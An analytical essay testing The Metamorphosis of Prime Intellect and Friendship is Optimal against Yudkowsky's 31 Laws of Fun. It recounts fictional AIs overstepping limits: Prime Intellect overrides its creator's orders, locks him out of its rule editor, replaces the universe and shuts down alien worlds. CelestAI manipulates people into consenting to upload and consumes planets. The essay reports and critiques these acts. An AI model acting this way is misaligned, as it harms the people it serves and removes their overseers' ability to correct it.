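# Fun Theory's criteria applied to Friendship is Optimal and The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

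## Fun Theory, Friendship is Optimal and The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Fun Theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of what would make life worth living once humanity has solved its ordinary problems, such as poverty, disease and death. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out in a series of essays in December 2008 and January 2009. The essays first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias and are now on LessWrong, the discussion site he started soon afterwards.

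Two stories describe futures of the kind that the essays discuss. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer gains complete control of matter and makes everybody immortal. In *Friendship is Optimal*, a long piece of fan fiction by the pseudonymous author Iceman, a computer moves humanity into a virtual world of talking ponies. In both worlds, an all-powerful machine looks after the inhabitants, and poverty, disease and compulsory work are gone, but it is unclear whether anyone should want to live there. According to *MLP*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, readers of the pony story split about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. Readers can use the claims of Fun Theory to make that disagreement more specific.

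### The essays

The essays are about how much fun there is in the universe, whether people would ever run out of it, and whether they could be having more. "Fun" here means what philosophers call eudaimonia, a life that goes well as a whole. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists twenty-six essays and describes the series as "a concrete theory of transhuman values", meaning the values of people who have grown well past present human limits.

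Yudkowsky had several reasons for wanting such a theory. Opponents of longer lifespans, and of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), often argue that people who lived for thousands of years would get bored. George Orwell complained that authors seem unable to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky worries that if nobody can picture a good future, people will lose the motivation to work towards one. He also uses the theory to argue against religious explanations of why God permits evil, since our world is clearly not arranged the way a benevolent designer would arrange it. Finally, he uses it to argue that human values have many separate parts, and that a powerful machine with a randomly chosen goal would therefore almost certainly leave a galaxy with nothing worth having.

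In the essay "Complex Novelty", he relates the boredom argument to a passage he quotes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). People in the novel live on as computer programs and can edit their own tastes. One of them, Peer, contentedly carves thousands of table legs.

In the essays, Yudkowsky ultimately asks readers whether, on reflection, they would want what he describes for themselves and for other people. The essays report no empirical findings, and no experiment could show that a reader who reflects and answers no is mistaken.

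In January 2009 Yudkowsky condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun*, which keeps the advice and leaves out the background theory. He addressed it to any author or futurist who wants to imagine a world that people might like to live in. Each law takes a few sentences and ends with the title of the essay it summarizes. Several laws concern daily activity, such as clearing away low-quality drudgery to make room for good challenges and introducing new experiences at about the speed at which people can learn from them. Others concern power. Citizens should not be "the pawns of more powerful gods", and Yudkowsky suggests that stable rules, the same for everyone, could support a good future better than a force that works on each life individually. He also warns against supplying people with artificially perfect romantic partners, which applies fairly directly to *Friendship is Optimal*. Yudkowsky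 adds that the list is incomplete (he never got round to humour), and he leaves satisfying all thirty-one laws at once as an exercise for the reader.

Yudkowsky calls the goal *eutopia*. Thomas More's "utopia" puns on the Greek for "no place" and "good place", and the changed spelling keeps only the second meaning. Yudkowsky means a future that would be good to live in, not one that only sounds good when announced. The first law illustrates the difference with the Christian heaven. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear of streets of gold and no more work, but might not find them much fun two months later. Yudkowsky therefore advises authors to describe a typical day for someone who has had time to get used to the place.

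Neither story was written to illustrate Fun Theory. Williams wrote his novel in 1994, fourteen years before the Fun Theory essays, and Iceman's story came out in 2012, more than three years after them. *31 Laws of Fun* mentions fictional worlds, including C. S. Lewis's Narnia and Iain Banks's Culture, but neither of these two. *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a set of notes by Williams with copyright dates of 1994 and 2002, includes a short passage headed "Fun Theory" in which he finds the idea unconvincing. Given those dates, he was presumably responding to an earlier version of it.

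The stories are also poor forecasts. Williams concedes in *Technical Background* that his account of how AI develops is not very realistic. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the fan fiction site Fimfiction, complains that no existing AI system resembles the one in Iceman's story. Neither point matters much here, because Fun Theory is about the lives people would lead in a future and hardly addresses how the technology came to exist.

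### The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Williams, a programmer from New Orleans, outlined the story in 1982 but put it aside because he didn't know how to end it. He returned to it in 1994 and wrote it in bursts that, by his estimate, totaled about fourteen days. TV Tropes' *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, an entry in a reader-written catalogue of plot devices, has him still writing in 1995. The novel first appeared in 2002 on Kuro5hin, a discussion site where Williams posted essays as "localroger". He later hosted it himself, according to his home page, localroger. A print edition followed, which probably explains why Goodreads' *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* gives 2006 as the year of first publication.

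Williams thinks the story makes a "profoundly depressing point" about humans and technology. He did not really agree with it in 1994, so he never tried very hard to find a publisher, which he says explains part of the delay. The book also contains extreme sexual violence, which he warns readers about on its front page.

The first main character is Lawrence, a computer scientist who has built a series of talking machines called Intellects. He knows that the military wants his work. To keep it out of their hands he withholds the source code and builds in a version of the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised for the robots in his own stories. In the second chapter Williams has one of the early machines explain them to a reporter:

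- The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being "or through inaction allow a human being to come to harm".
- The Second Law requires it to obey humans, unless they order it to harm another human.
- The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence and stay ready for action, unless this conflicts with the other two.

When the reporter presses it, the machine adds that under the Second Law its owner's orders outweigh a stranger's, but the First Law protects everyone equally.

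The chip company ChipTec then pays for a far larger machine, Prime Intellect, whose processors communicate through a newly discovered faster-than-light effect. Two military men pressure Lawrence for a weapon. He refuses, and the company decides to close the project within two months. Prime Intellect looks for a practical application that might save Lawrence's job and its own existence. Using the company's test data, it works out the physics of the effect in less than a minute and discovers that it can move and alter matter at a distance.

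Lawrence has little time to react, and he uses it to add rules. One makes it a serious violation of the First Law to alter a human being's position, composition or other characteristics without permission. Another makes it a serious violation to interpret the contents of a person's mind to understand or predict their actions. The machine accepts both. Lawrence then tries to forbid the use of any technology to manipulate a person's environment without permission, but the machine rejects this rule because the rule conflicts with something the First Law is already making the machine do.

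Prime Intellect is saving a life. In a hospital less than two kilometres away, a nurse has unknowingly given a fatal dose of morphine to Caroline Hubert, who is 106 years old and dying of cancer. Without asking her, Prime Intellect restarts her heart, removes the morphine from her body molecule by molecule, and then removes the tumours. Lawrence ranked altering people without permission one grade below directly causing a death, but the duty to keep Caroline alive evidently outweighs that prohibition. The machine then enlarges itself to help her better, reads a medical encyclopaedia, and learns that her remaining trouble is old age, which will kill every other human being too unless something stops it. Lawrence understands the danger and could still try the circuit breakers in the basement, but he cannot bring himself to do it.

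The novel calls the event that follows the Change. After it, Prime Intellect controls matter and no human being can die. Williams's notes date it to about 1988. According to TV Tropes, the machine for a while designs separate planets for people who would rather not share their land. Then it moves all of humanity into an artificial world where nobody can come to harm, which the novel calls Cyberspace. No physical world remains outside Cyberspace, because Prime Intellect has replaced the physical universe with a record of the properties that matter to humans. The record includes human bodies and takes much less computation to maintain.

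The main story takes place about six centuries later. Inhabitants of Cyberspace can have any object or surroundings they ask for. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, the machine provides for "every stated human desire", and the word "stated" matters because of the rule about minds. Inhabitants can even have pain, because Prime Intellect interprets the First Law as allowing temporary harm that people volunteer for. Under a Death Contract, the machine agrees to leave a person in danger until the instant of death, then restores them completely. Inhabitants cannot die permanently or repair the machine.

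Williams describes his characters as people who can no longer grow in a direction that interests them. Lawrence, in his account, cannot fix the computer. Caroline, young again and unable to die, has had her lifelong course diverted in a direction she does not want. According to the jacket copy, she can get anything "except the sense that her life has meaning", and she passes the time in a sport whose players die elaborately and then come back. Fred's interest was killing, and he cannot kill anybody. The comparison is uncomfortable because Williams gives Caroline and Fred the same diagnosis, while most readers will sympathize with Caroline and be glad that the machine has stopped Fred. Caroline eventually sets out to find and confront Lawrence, which leads to a last chapter on an Earth without other people.

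### Friendship is Optimal

TV Tropes dates Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* to late 2012. The story appeared on Fimfiction, a site for fan fiction about the children's television series *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. Iceman has since allowed other people to write in the same setting, and they have written many stories. Iceman wrote the original partly to draw attention to AI research and safety, but according to TV Tropes, some readers had to be told that it is cosmic horror and not a wish come true.

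The plot starts in a version of 2011 in which AI research is about thirty years ahead of ours. Hasbro, the toy company behind the ponies, commissions an online game from a studio called Hofvarpnir. Hanna, who runs the studio, is one of the world's leading experts on AI. An AI she made for an earlier game showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and the studio shut it down. She fears that somebody else will build something worse, and the story hints that she has a fair idea of what her own machine will do and chooses it as the best outcome available. The machine, CelestAI, takes the form of Princess Celestia, the ruler of the ponies' country, Equestria. Hanna gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies".

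CelestAI soon expands beyond the game and invents uploading, which permanently transfers a person's mind into Equestria and destroys the human body. Everyone who uploads becomes a pony. Hanna's restrictions prevent CelestAI from coercing anyone, and it must get spoken or written consent before it uploads people or alters their minds in other ways. But the consent need not be informed, and the program's definition of coercion does not include manipulation. Hanna's colleague Lars despises the ponies as girlish, so CelestAI gets him drunk to make him easier to persuade.

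Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill. Later, people who do essential but unsatisfying jobs start to leave, ordinary life outside begins to break down, and staying behind becomes harder to defend. Nearly everyone eventually uploads. The last man on Earth dies without having agreed to upload. CelestAI then converts the planet into computing hardware, followed by other worlds and most of the life on them.

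An inhabitant of Equestria lives in a shard, a part of the virtual world that CelestAI arranges for one person or a few. The scenery and the other ponies are there for the benefit of the humans inside. The story's main example is David, a young man whom CelestAI persuades to upload by appealing to his loneliness and lack of success in dating. He becomes a pony called Light Sparks, in a shard with about twenty mares to every stallion. His partner there is Butterscotch, a character from the game whom he once defended against bullies. After he arrives, CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own, so that she becomes a person in some fuller sense. He has to learn magic from nothing, almost certainly because he values starting from nothing. His old friend James, now called Dark Roast, runs a coffee shop that connects to the shard only occasionally.

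Ponies do not age or fall ill, and they feel only minor pain. A pony who "dies" wakes up in hospital. Ponies still eat and have sex, but CelestAI has removed the bodily functions that nobody enjoys. During uploading, it also changes new arrivals' minds so that they can move their pony bodies as if they had done so for years and find other ponies attractive. It makes larger changes on request. Lars, now called Hoppy Times, is miserable for his first month and asks CelestAI to make him enjoy being a pony. He enjoys it from then on, mostly by drinking and having sex. Hanna also uploads and becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister.

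Nobody in Equestria can have a human body, or any satisfaction unrelated to friendship and ponies. CelestAI does let people die if they ask and it is convinced that dying would satisfy their values.

### The two instructions compared

| | Prime Intellect | CelestAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why the builder made it | To prove that he could build a thinking machine | To run a game, and to get in ahead of a more dangerous AI |
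| Instruction | Prevent harm to humans, then obey them | Satisfy everybody's values |
| Fixed condition | Orders give way whenever they conflict with preventing harm | Satisfaction must come through friendship and ponies |
| How people enter its world | The machine puts them there | Each person agrees, often under heavy manipulation |
| Interpreting people's minds | A serious violation of the First Law | Central to how the machine works |
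| Permanent death | Never | Sometimes, on request |

Prime Intellect's instruction consists of a prohibition and a duty to obey. Neither includes a view of what would be good for Caroline, beyond keeping her safe and giving her what she asks for. Williams makes much the same complaint in his notes. He argues that the Three Laws do not separate the short-term goals of a particular task from the higher goals that would define the machine's reason for existing, and that Prime Intellect instead has a set of immediate human desires to serve. He thinks this might be good enough for a machine that only has to pass for human in conversation, but is hopeless for one with godlike power.

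The order of the laws also matters. Long before the Change, a gunman opens fire on Lawrence in a television studio, and afterwards Prime Intellect refuses to appear on the monitor if Lawrence goes back on stage. When Lawrence tries to order it to appear, Prime Intellect tells him that it cannot obey because the First Law comes before the Second. He is annoyed and rather proud. The same ranking later keeps Prime Intellect from letting Caroline die permanently.

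CelestAI acts on what people value, whether or not they have asked for it, so it can do things that Prime Intellect has no instruction to do. It can let Light Sparks struggle with his magic because the struggle is part of what he wants. But CelestAI also arranges what people ask for. When Lars learns that it could have changed his mind for him from the start, he asks why it didn't set things up so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realizes that it had done this by putting him through the miserable month.

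The condition about ponies works differently, because CelestAI won't waive it however many more values that would satisfy. If someone's values have no place for ponies, CelestAI still looks for a way to satisfy them with ponies, and it makes only small compromises. For example, Equestrians are vegetarians, but those who miss meat can eat plants that taste like it.

Despite these differences, both builders protect people's bodies and minds with a rule about permission, but neither protects their surroundings. Lawrence sees the danger and tries to write the missing rule, but he is a few minutes too late. Hanna's restrictions go no further than banning coercion, as her program defines it. So Prime Intellect can replace the universe around people without asking them, and CelestAI can rearrange the circumstances of a person's life until the person asks to upload.

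## How to test a fictional world against essays about the future

Fun Theory is mostly about whether people live well. A reader could think that the people in Prime Intellect's and CelestAI's worlds do, and still condemn the way they were brought there. The thirty-one laws are advice, such as "life should contain novelty," so a reader cannot judge a finished story by them directly. The reader has to turn each law into a question, decide which scenes count as evidence, and accept that some questions will have no answer.

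### The procedure

For example, Yudkowsky points out in the sixteenth law of *31 Laws of Fun* that our ancestors had some real control over the politics of their band, while almost nobody today could argue Congress out of a bad decision.

1. **State the criterion as a question that the story could answer either way.** Here, could an ordinary inhabitant argue whoever is in charge out of a bad decision?
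2. **Find what the story shows of an ordinary day long after people arrived.** Almost six centuries after the Change, Lawrence tells Caroline that he has tried to talk Prime Intellect out of one of its worst decisions and failed. Caroline does argue the machine into a crisis soon afterwards, but that is one extraordinary conversation, and Prime Intellect pays her far more attention than it pays most people.
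3. **Decide whether the world's rules or one character's temperament explain what happens.** Prime Intellect has locked Lawrence out of the Debugger, the tool he once used to edit its rules. A more patient or more charming person would face the same lock.
4. **Record a pass, a fail, or "not shown".** Cyberspace fails this one.

The second step is Yudkowsky's "typical day" rule. He gives a further reason for it in his January 2009 essay *Eutopia is Scary*. He had begun to suspect that his older, more reassuring visions of the future appealed to people in constant danger of death, but were less suited to the everyday life of someone less frightened. Both stories contain this kind of good news. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Caroline recovers on her deathbed, and in *Friendship is Optimal*, terminally ill people become healthy ponies. Almost anyone would be glad of that, but readers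 learn little from it about how these characters will spend the next century.

The rule also corrects for bad starts. If the story stopped after Lars's first month in Equestria, that month would count heavily against the place. The story continues, and Lars comes to like Equestria, but only because CelestAI alters his mind. Yudkowsky writes of someone who has "been adapting to Utopia for a while", which seems to assume that the person does the adapting. Lars's later days are therefore evidence of how his life feels, but weaker evidence that Equestria suits people like him.

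Vivid scenes can also mislead, because they may show what a world permits rather than how people there usually live. To reach Lawrence, Caroline spends eighty-six days in a derelict spaceship, where she builds an outrigger canoe, and then just over half a year at sea. The work is hard and skilled, and she could fail. But Lawrence designed the journey to keep visitors away, and Caroline cannot call on Prime Intellect while she is on his planet, so her voyage is not typical of life in Cyberspace.

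The third step is harder to apply to Equestria, because CelestAI can change a person's temperament and arranges each shard around the person living in it. It helps to ask whether someone with different tastes would encounter the same thing. Everybody in Equestria has a pony's body, so that is a rule of the world. Lars spends his time drinking, but not everyone does, so his habits mostly reflect his own tastes.

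The grade "not shown" is necessary because readers can't look up facts about an invented world that the text leaves out. For example, Lawrence says that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death, but he says almost nothing about what they do all day, so it would be a mistake to give Cyberspace a passing grade for their lives. Authors sometimes fill gaps outside the story. According to TV Tropes, Iceman said that CelestAI values the ponies it creates as much as it values humans. Such remarks help, but a scene is better evidence. Other people's stories set in Iceman's world are not evidence about his version of it.

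### The criteria

Yudkowsky doesn't sort his laws by subject, so the table puts twenty-six of them into five groups and numbers the laws in his order.

| Group | Main question | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Do people do difficult things for themselves? | Good challenges replace drudgery (3); life engages senses, body and brain (6); people act by their own strength (10) and grow stronger over time (11) |
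| Novelty | Is there always something new that they can learn from? | New experience (4); intelligence grows at a manageable speed (5); excitement and not boredom (7); life keeps improving (8), in ways that come as pleasant surprises (9); people make discoveries for themselves (20) |
| Pleasure | Do they enjoy their lives, and for good reasons? | No compulsory enjoyment (2); events have lasting consequences (12); changes to minds are rare and small (23); joy outweighs pain (24); people are spontaneously cheerful (26) and free of existential gloom (29) |
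| Control | Do they steer their own lives? | People plan their own futures (13); no gods on their playing field (14); a say in politics (16); no harmful options (17) or constant dangerous temptations (18), but no smothering protection either (19) |
| Companions | Do they need other people, and do other people need them? | Communities small enough to stand out in (15); complicated relationships with real minds (21); solvable romantic problems (22); something to care about besides oneself (30) |

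Some of these laws could go elsewhere. Law 17 is about harmful options, but it bears on challenge as much as on control, because Yudkowsky adds that an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse the easy way. Law 23 is partly about control, since it matters who is changing whose mind.

The remaining five laws are about how to imagine or write a good future. Law 1 is the typical day rule. Laws 25, 27 and 28 are advice to authors not to fear a loud, shocking or unfamiliar world, and law 31 is about plot. A world can't really pass or fail these laws, but they help explain how a reader can misjudge one.

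### Disgust, protagonists and plots

Readers may well first react to either world with disgust, whether at turning into a pony or at the violence Caroline's circle volunteers for. Yudkowsky thinks such reactions are a poor guide. In *Eutopia is Scary* he imagines dropping Benjamin Franklin into the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but much of it would still disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky expects a good future to upset us in the same way, because it would be better than our world, not because of a hidden flaw.

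Yudkowsky invented a fictional world where he would be out of place, adding any arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. One was to abolish textbooks and make it rude to discuss science in public, so that people could have the fun of finding things out for themselves. He disliked this idea because he had always thought of science as public knowledge, but after a while he found himself wanting to live in that world.

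One commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* questioned the Franklin argument by asking how we know that the world has improved since Franklin's time, given that he might be horrified by things that really are horrifying. Another replied that the shocks would be of two kinds: actual evils, such as nuclear bombs, and taboos that people have rightly dropped. A further reply pointed out that people who held those taboos probably counted them among their deepest values. The objection seems sound, and the example will persuade only readers who already believe in moral progress. The test needs the weaker claim that disgust alone does not settle whether a world is bad.

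Being frightening doesn't show that a world is good, either. Yudkowsky thinks the vast majority of possible changes would make things worse, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs. Cold Takes' *visualizing utopia*, a blog post that lays out a range of possible utopias, predicts that the most radical ones will sound both more perfect and more scary. Equestria and Cyberspace are about as radical as utopias get, so we should expect them to frighten people whether or not they are good places to live.

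Disgust is still useful as a prompt to look for a criterion. A reader repelled by how CelestAI makes new arrivals find ponies attractive can turn to law 23, which advises authors to consider changing the environment before changing minds. If no law fits, the reader may be reacting to mere strangeness or to a problem the list omits, since Yudkowsky admits that it has gaps.

Protagonists cause a different problem, because novelists tend to choose people who will make trouble. Williams's figures show how unusual Caroline is. Four or five people a day have accepted Lawrence's challenge to visitors for almost two hundred years, or roughly 300,000 in total, and only eight reached him before Caroline. Five were Death Jockeys like her, who congratulated him on an excellent puzzle and left, and three were fans, while Caroline comes to accuse him. By this time, humans outnumber the former populations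 of four hundred inhabited planets, but the reader sees most of Cyberspace through one of its angriest residents.

She may still have noticed a rule that affects everyone, which the third step of the procedure tests. But her misery alone isn't enough to show that the world makes people miserable. *Friendship is Optimal* has the opposite problem, because Iceman needs characters whom CelestAI can win over. David is lonely, and TV Tropes describes Lars as a stand-in for the average person who cares about wealth and status. Both men end up content, but that doesn't show that everybody would.

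Readers can also confuse what a story needs with what a life needs. A peaceful and happy life might be worth having even if it would make a very dull novel. *how the ethisizer almost broke story*, an essay by a professional storyteller on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up a problem from Yudkowsky's "Serious Stories": writing manuals insist that stories must contain conflict, and every utopia so far has been a place where you wouldn't want to live.

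Yudkowsky marks the difference himself in four of the laws:

- Law 6 says that a world could engage people fully by resembling the ancestral savanna, or by changing their brains and bodies to suit other surroundings. He advises authors to concentrate on the savanna.
- Law 14 gives two ways to stop people feeling overshadowed by superior beings. One is to keep such beings off their playing field, and the other is to change people so that they don't mind. He rules out the second for stories written for humans.
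- Law 24 considers a world with less pain and a world with none. Stories "cannot take the second path", he says, whatever its merits in real life.
- Law 31 warns authors not to rely on a villain who is about to kill everybody. They have to find something less awful for their characters to care about.

A world does not fail law 24 merely because nobody in it suffers, and ponies with only minor aches may be living quite well. The crisis at the end of Williams's novel is there because the plot needed an ending, and it does not show that life in Cyberspace was bad before then.

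### Living there, getting there, and the alternatives

Even when used carefully, the criteria only help judge whether a world is good to live in. People may also want to know whether the way it came about was acceptable, and whether it is better than what would probably have happened otherwise. The answers to these three questions could differ for Rachel, a minor character in Iceman's story. She is a young girl who runs away from her abusive mother to an uploading centre and becomes a pegasus called Almond Tart. She may have a good life in Equestria, and almost anything might be better than going home, but few people would think that a frightened child can validly agree to have her body destroyed.

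Fun Theory mainly helps with the first question. Yudkowsky says in *Eutopia is Scary* that he is discussing good outcomes, not "evil means to a good end". *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) makes a related distinction between Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance that humanity avoids a future of almost no value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if it does. The laws of fun are about Flourishing, while the defense that CelestAI prevents extinction is about Surviving.

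The fate of non-human life shows that the laws can leave a great deal unprotected. At the time of the Change, aliens lived on four hundred worlds and greatly outnumbered humanity. Lawrence had defined "human" in a way that excluded animals and aliens, so the First Law did not protect the aliens. Prime Intellect saw only a very small risk that they might one day do to humans what it could do to them, and it shut their worlds down. Lawrence insists that these worlds still exist and are merely "inactive", but he admits that Prime Intellect will probably never restart them, and Caroline says that in that case they are dead.

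When CelestAI converts planets into hardware, it kills the non-human life on Earth and, later, intelligent species elsewhere. It spares one species, in a distant galaxy, and persuades its members to upload. They have six limbs, but their brains are similar enough to ours to meet its definition of a human. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' reactions, lists what the other inhabited planets must have gone through among the story's most frightening ideas.

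The ponies will probably never find out about any of this, and a typical day in Equestria would feel the same if the galaxy had been empty. Law 30 comes closest to addressing the problem, since Yudkowsky says there that people in a better world might care about "outside minds". But a pony who cared about other species would be less happy if she learned the truth, so CelestAI could do better on some criteria by not telling her. This is a good reason to judge the harm a world causes separately from the lives in it.

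Consent raises a similar difficulty. Prime Intellect moved humanity into Cyberspace without asking anyone, but it enforces the contracts that Death Jockeys sign there, even if they change their minds. After Caroline drove a woman named AnneMarie permanently insane under a contract with no end date, Prime Intellect began to require time limits. CelestAI asks first, but it accepts uninformed consent that most legal systems would reject. In both worlds, people might live well after a move they never properly agreed to.

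Williams has Prime Intellect compare the Change with the alternative of reversing it. For each action it considers, it divides the impact of acting, under one of its Laws, by the impact of not acting, and it must act if the result falls below one. The figure for reversing the Change was 37 before AnneMarie's breakdown and is 4.6 when Caroline arrives. Lawrence attributes much of the machine's doubt to the aliens, since humans have become so strange that the aliens look more human by comparison. But the figure only compares harms, so the Change could be less harmful than its reversal and still leave people with nothing worth doing.

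CelestAI has a stronger case here because the alternatives in Iceman's story are dreadful. CelestAI destroyed one rival AI that was about to release a plague that would have forced everybody's face into something like a smile. Eldraeverse's *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a post on a science fiction setting's website, calls the humans in the story absurdly lucky compared with what most attempts to build such a machine would produce. It also objects to CelestAI's loose consent rules and lack of ethical constraints.

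The comparison also depends on when it is made. Late in the story, Lars complains that his fortune is becoming worthless because so many people have left for Equestria. By then uploading may well be better than staying, but CelestAI shouldn't get credit for offering an escape from a collapse that it caused by uploading so many people. The fairer comparison is with the world as it would have been without CelestAI. Apart from the rival AIs, the story gives readers little information about that world.

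## Testing whether challenge is real

Yudkowsky sets out most of his views on challenge in the essay "High Challenge". He starts from a familiar prediction that machines will one day do all the work, even intellectual work like engineering, while people sit back and own the capital. Would people then be bored? The usual answer is that they could play computer games, and Yudkowsky follows it to an absurd conclusion:

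1. People play games far more advanced than ours. But games contain tasks that take effort, and some players get stuck or bored.
2. Programmers therefore write software that takes over the hard parts.
3. Now one programmer is making the game harder while another makes it easier, which looks like a waste. It would be simpler to make the game easy from the start. If people play to collect gold and experience points, an easier game pays out faster and should be more fun.
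4. The easiest possible game is a screen that says "YOU WIN", forever. Somebody might even build a robot to stare at it.

The argument goes wrong in the third step, because most players want to earn the points and don't want them for their own sake. One commenter on the essay mentioned *Progress Quest*, a real game that parodies role-playing games by playing itself while its owner watches the numbers go up.

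Yudkowsky also points out that a computer game is a kind of synthetic work. People who abolish work and then fill their days with games have brought work back in an artificial and often more isolated form. His ideal is "removing low-quality work to make way for high-quality work" rather than getting rid of work altogether. A world meets this criterion if its inhabitants still have difficult things to do and those things are better than the ones they gave up.

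### Goals that end and activities that last

Many goals can't serve as the long-run meaning of a life, because people can achieve them and then have nothing left to do. Yudkowsky says such goals concern 3D states, meaning how the universe is arranged at one moment. He recommends valuing 4D states, which include how things unfold over time. Suppose one woman practises the piano for ten years, and a machine gives another woman the same skill on the last day of those ten years. Their skill is equal at the final moment, but someone who values 4D states can still prefer the life that included the practice.

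One commenter objected that the brain stores memories physically, so a snapshot of the present already contains the past. But a machine that can install a skill can presumably also install memories of practising it, and then the two women would match completely. Anyone who still thinks the first woman had the better decade is using a 4D valuation.

*The Person As Input*, a post on the LessWrong viewer GreaterWrong, offers a simple way to sort goals into roughly these two kinds, which is to ask whether you would want the task done without going through the steps. Most people would gladly have a clean toilet without cleaning it, but few would want to reach the end of a film without watching it.

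Yudkowsky makes an exception for urgent problems. Suppose someone has worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years, learning new skills and making friends, and then an alien superintelligence offers the finished cure for thirty dollars. He thinks the researcher should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun in solving the problem. Curing cancer is worthwhile now, but nobody should want to keep cancer around to give a future civilization something to do.

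The exception covers much of what Prime Intellect does on its first night. Caroline was dying of cancer, and the machine cured her without any effort on her part. Whatever else was wrong with this, she did not lose a challenge worth having. By Fun Theory's criteria, then, Cyberspace is not flawed merely because disease ended there without a struggle. On the novel's front page, Williams lists what the best possible future would lack, including war, famine and fear, and ends with "...and nothing to do", which is the only item that counts against Cyberspace here.

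Yudkowsky also asks whether the valuable process could be passive, as in the Buddhist heaven. He observes that human brains evolved to solve problems, and that even idle thoughts come from parts of the brain designed for that. But he doesn't think human nature justifies anything by itself. His answer is just that he would not prefer to be a passive experiencer or to turn into a "happy blob", and the essay contains little to persuade readers who would.

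### What makes a victory count

At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky uses a running race to explain the three things a real challenge requires, which he calls "the journey, the destination and the traveler". The first is true effort, so the runner must rely on her own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button that says "Win". The second is true victory, so the other racers must be real and she must have a real chance of losing. The third is true experience, so a conscious being must run the race, because an unconscious process that imitates a race is worth nothing however often it runs.

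Yudkowsky is worried about an external optimization process, something outside the race that steers events toward a result it has chosen. A runner's victory can still be real if it follows from the laws of physics. He also treats effort as a matter of degree. Because runners don't design their own leg muscles, he considers a race between robot cars a purer contest between the cars' designers than a footrace is between runners. When commenters objected that the designers didn't design their own brains either, he replied that he had written "purer", not "pure".

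Yudkowsky's "Emotional Involvement" adds the condition that events in a good life must have lasting consequences. He published it on 6 January 2009, according to *seq rerun emotional involvement*, a later LessWrong discussion thread. Some video games have moved him to tears, but he found even these less powerful than giving significant help to one real person. Saving a game's world changes nothing in the rest of the player's life. He rejects a future of playing excellent games forever, even difficult and novel ones, because it would split life into disconnected episodes. He expects the same lack of passion wherever people get what they want instantly, without working for it.

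He explains this by evolution. Our strongest emotions attach to events that mattered most to our ancestors' reproduction, such as having a child, finding food when starving, or seeing a tiger chase their child.

Some of the commenters' experiences don't fit the rule very well. One remembered playing the racing game *F-Zero* at about twelve, crashing just before the end of a race, and lying on the floor for several minutes, nearly catatonic. So a game without lasting consequences can produce very strong feelings, at least briefly. The rule is easier to defend as a claim about whole lives. An evening of chess with a friend is still good even if it leaves only a memory, but we might feel differently about a thousand years of nothing but such evenings.

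### Death Contracts

By default, Prime Intellect treats every goal as a 3D goal. A person who asks to be on top of a mountain is put there. Because of Lawrence's rule about minds, Prime Intellect can't check her mind to learn whether she would rather have climbed. Anyone who wants difficulty has to ask it in advance not to help, and the Death Contract is the most extreme way of asking. Under that contract, a climber can really fall, though Prime Intellect will restore her when she dies.

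The sport that Caroline and the other Death Jockeys have made out of these contracts clearly involves true experience, since the danger frightens them and the injuries hurt. It can also involve effort. Caroline is in excellent physical shape and has practised swimming and many other "useless skills", as Williams calls them, and she keeps these skills after each death.

Victory is harder to find. An ordinary climber's achievement includes getting down alive. A Death Jockey can make her death more or less impressive, but Prime Intellect guarantees that she will be alive tomorrow whatever she does, so survival can't be part of her achievement.

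Prime Intellect holds players to their contracts, so they at least have no easy way out that would make the challenge feel less real. Williams shows that this is a close decision. When a player changes her mind, the ratio Prime Intellect calculates for the contract falls to about 1.06, barely above the level at which it would have to step in. Lawrence remarks that the hobby might not exist if Prime Intellect had a slightly different opinion of it.

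Restoring the dead also lets people take physical risks they would otherwise refuse. A commenter on "High Challenge" wrote that he loved fighting but, as a father, wasn't willing to risk injury, so he fought in an online game, which he considered a poor substitute. A Death Contract would let him fight for real without leaving his children fatherless. For people like him, dangerous sport in Cyberspace might be better than anything available now.

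Above all, the contracts lack lasting consequences. The player comes back whole and can do the same thing again next week. AnneMarie's contract had the most lasting consequences, but it was a catastrophe. Her breakdown lowered the ratio for contracts from 1.12 to 0.99, and Prime Intellect set new time limits to prevent a repeat, which raised the ratio to 1.06.

### Caroline's journey to Lawrence

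Lawrence's Task, the ordeal he sets for his visitors, comes much closer to what Yudkowsky asks for. At the starting point, Caroline reads on stone tablets that Lawrence sincerely hopes she will fail. Prime Intellect does not sustain her body there, so she needs food. The sun rises fast and is so hot that her hair nearly catches fire as she sprints between boulders. It rises again when she is halfway through a long swim to the wrecked spaceship, and she survives by diving repeatedly until it sets. Inside the ship, in complete darkness, she jumps a gap in the floor and clears it by a few centimetres.

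If the sun had killed Caroline, she would have dropped out of the Task, and Prime Intellect would presumably have restored her somewhere else. She is risking her chance to confront Lawrence rather than her life, but she cares about that chance a great deal.

It is less obvious that nobody arranged for her to win. The ship contains food, tools and batteries that still work, and Caroline knows everything is there for her benefit. But designing a course that someone could finish doesn't determine who will finish it. Lawrence plainly didn't want Caroline to succeed, and she doesn't use the solution he seems to have had in mind. The ship is built around a huge computer whose circuit boards resemble Prime Intellect's original hardware, and visitors are evidently supposed to repair it and fly to him. Caroline refuses, because waking a copy of Prime Intellect would feel like approving of the original,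 and decides to build a boat instead.

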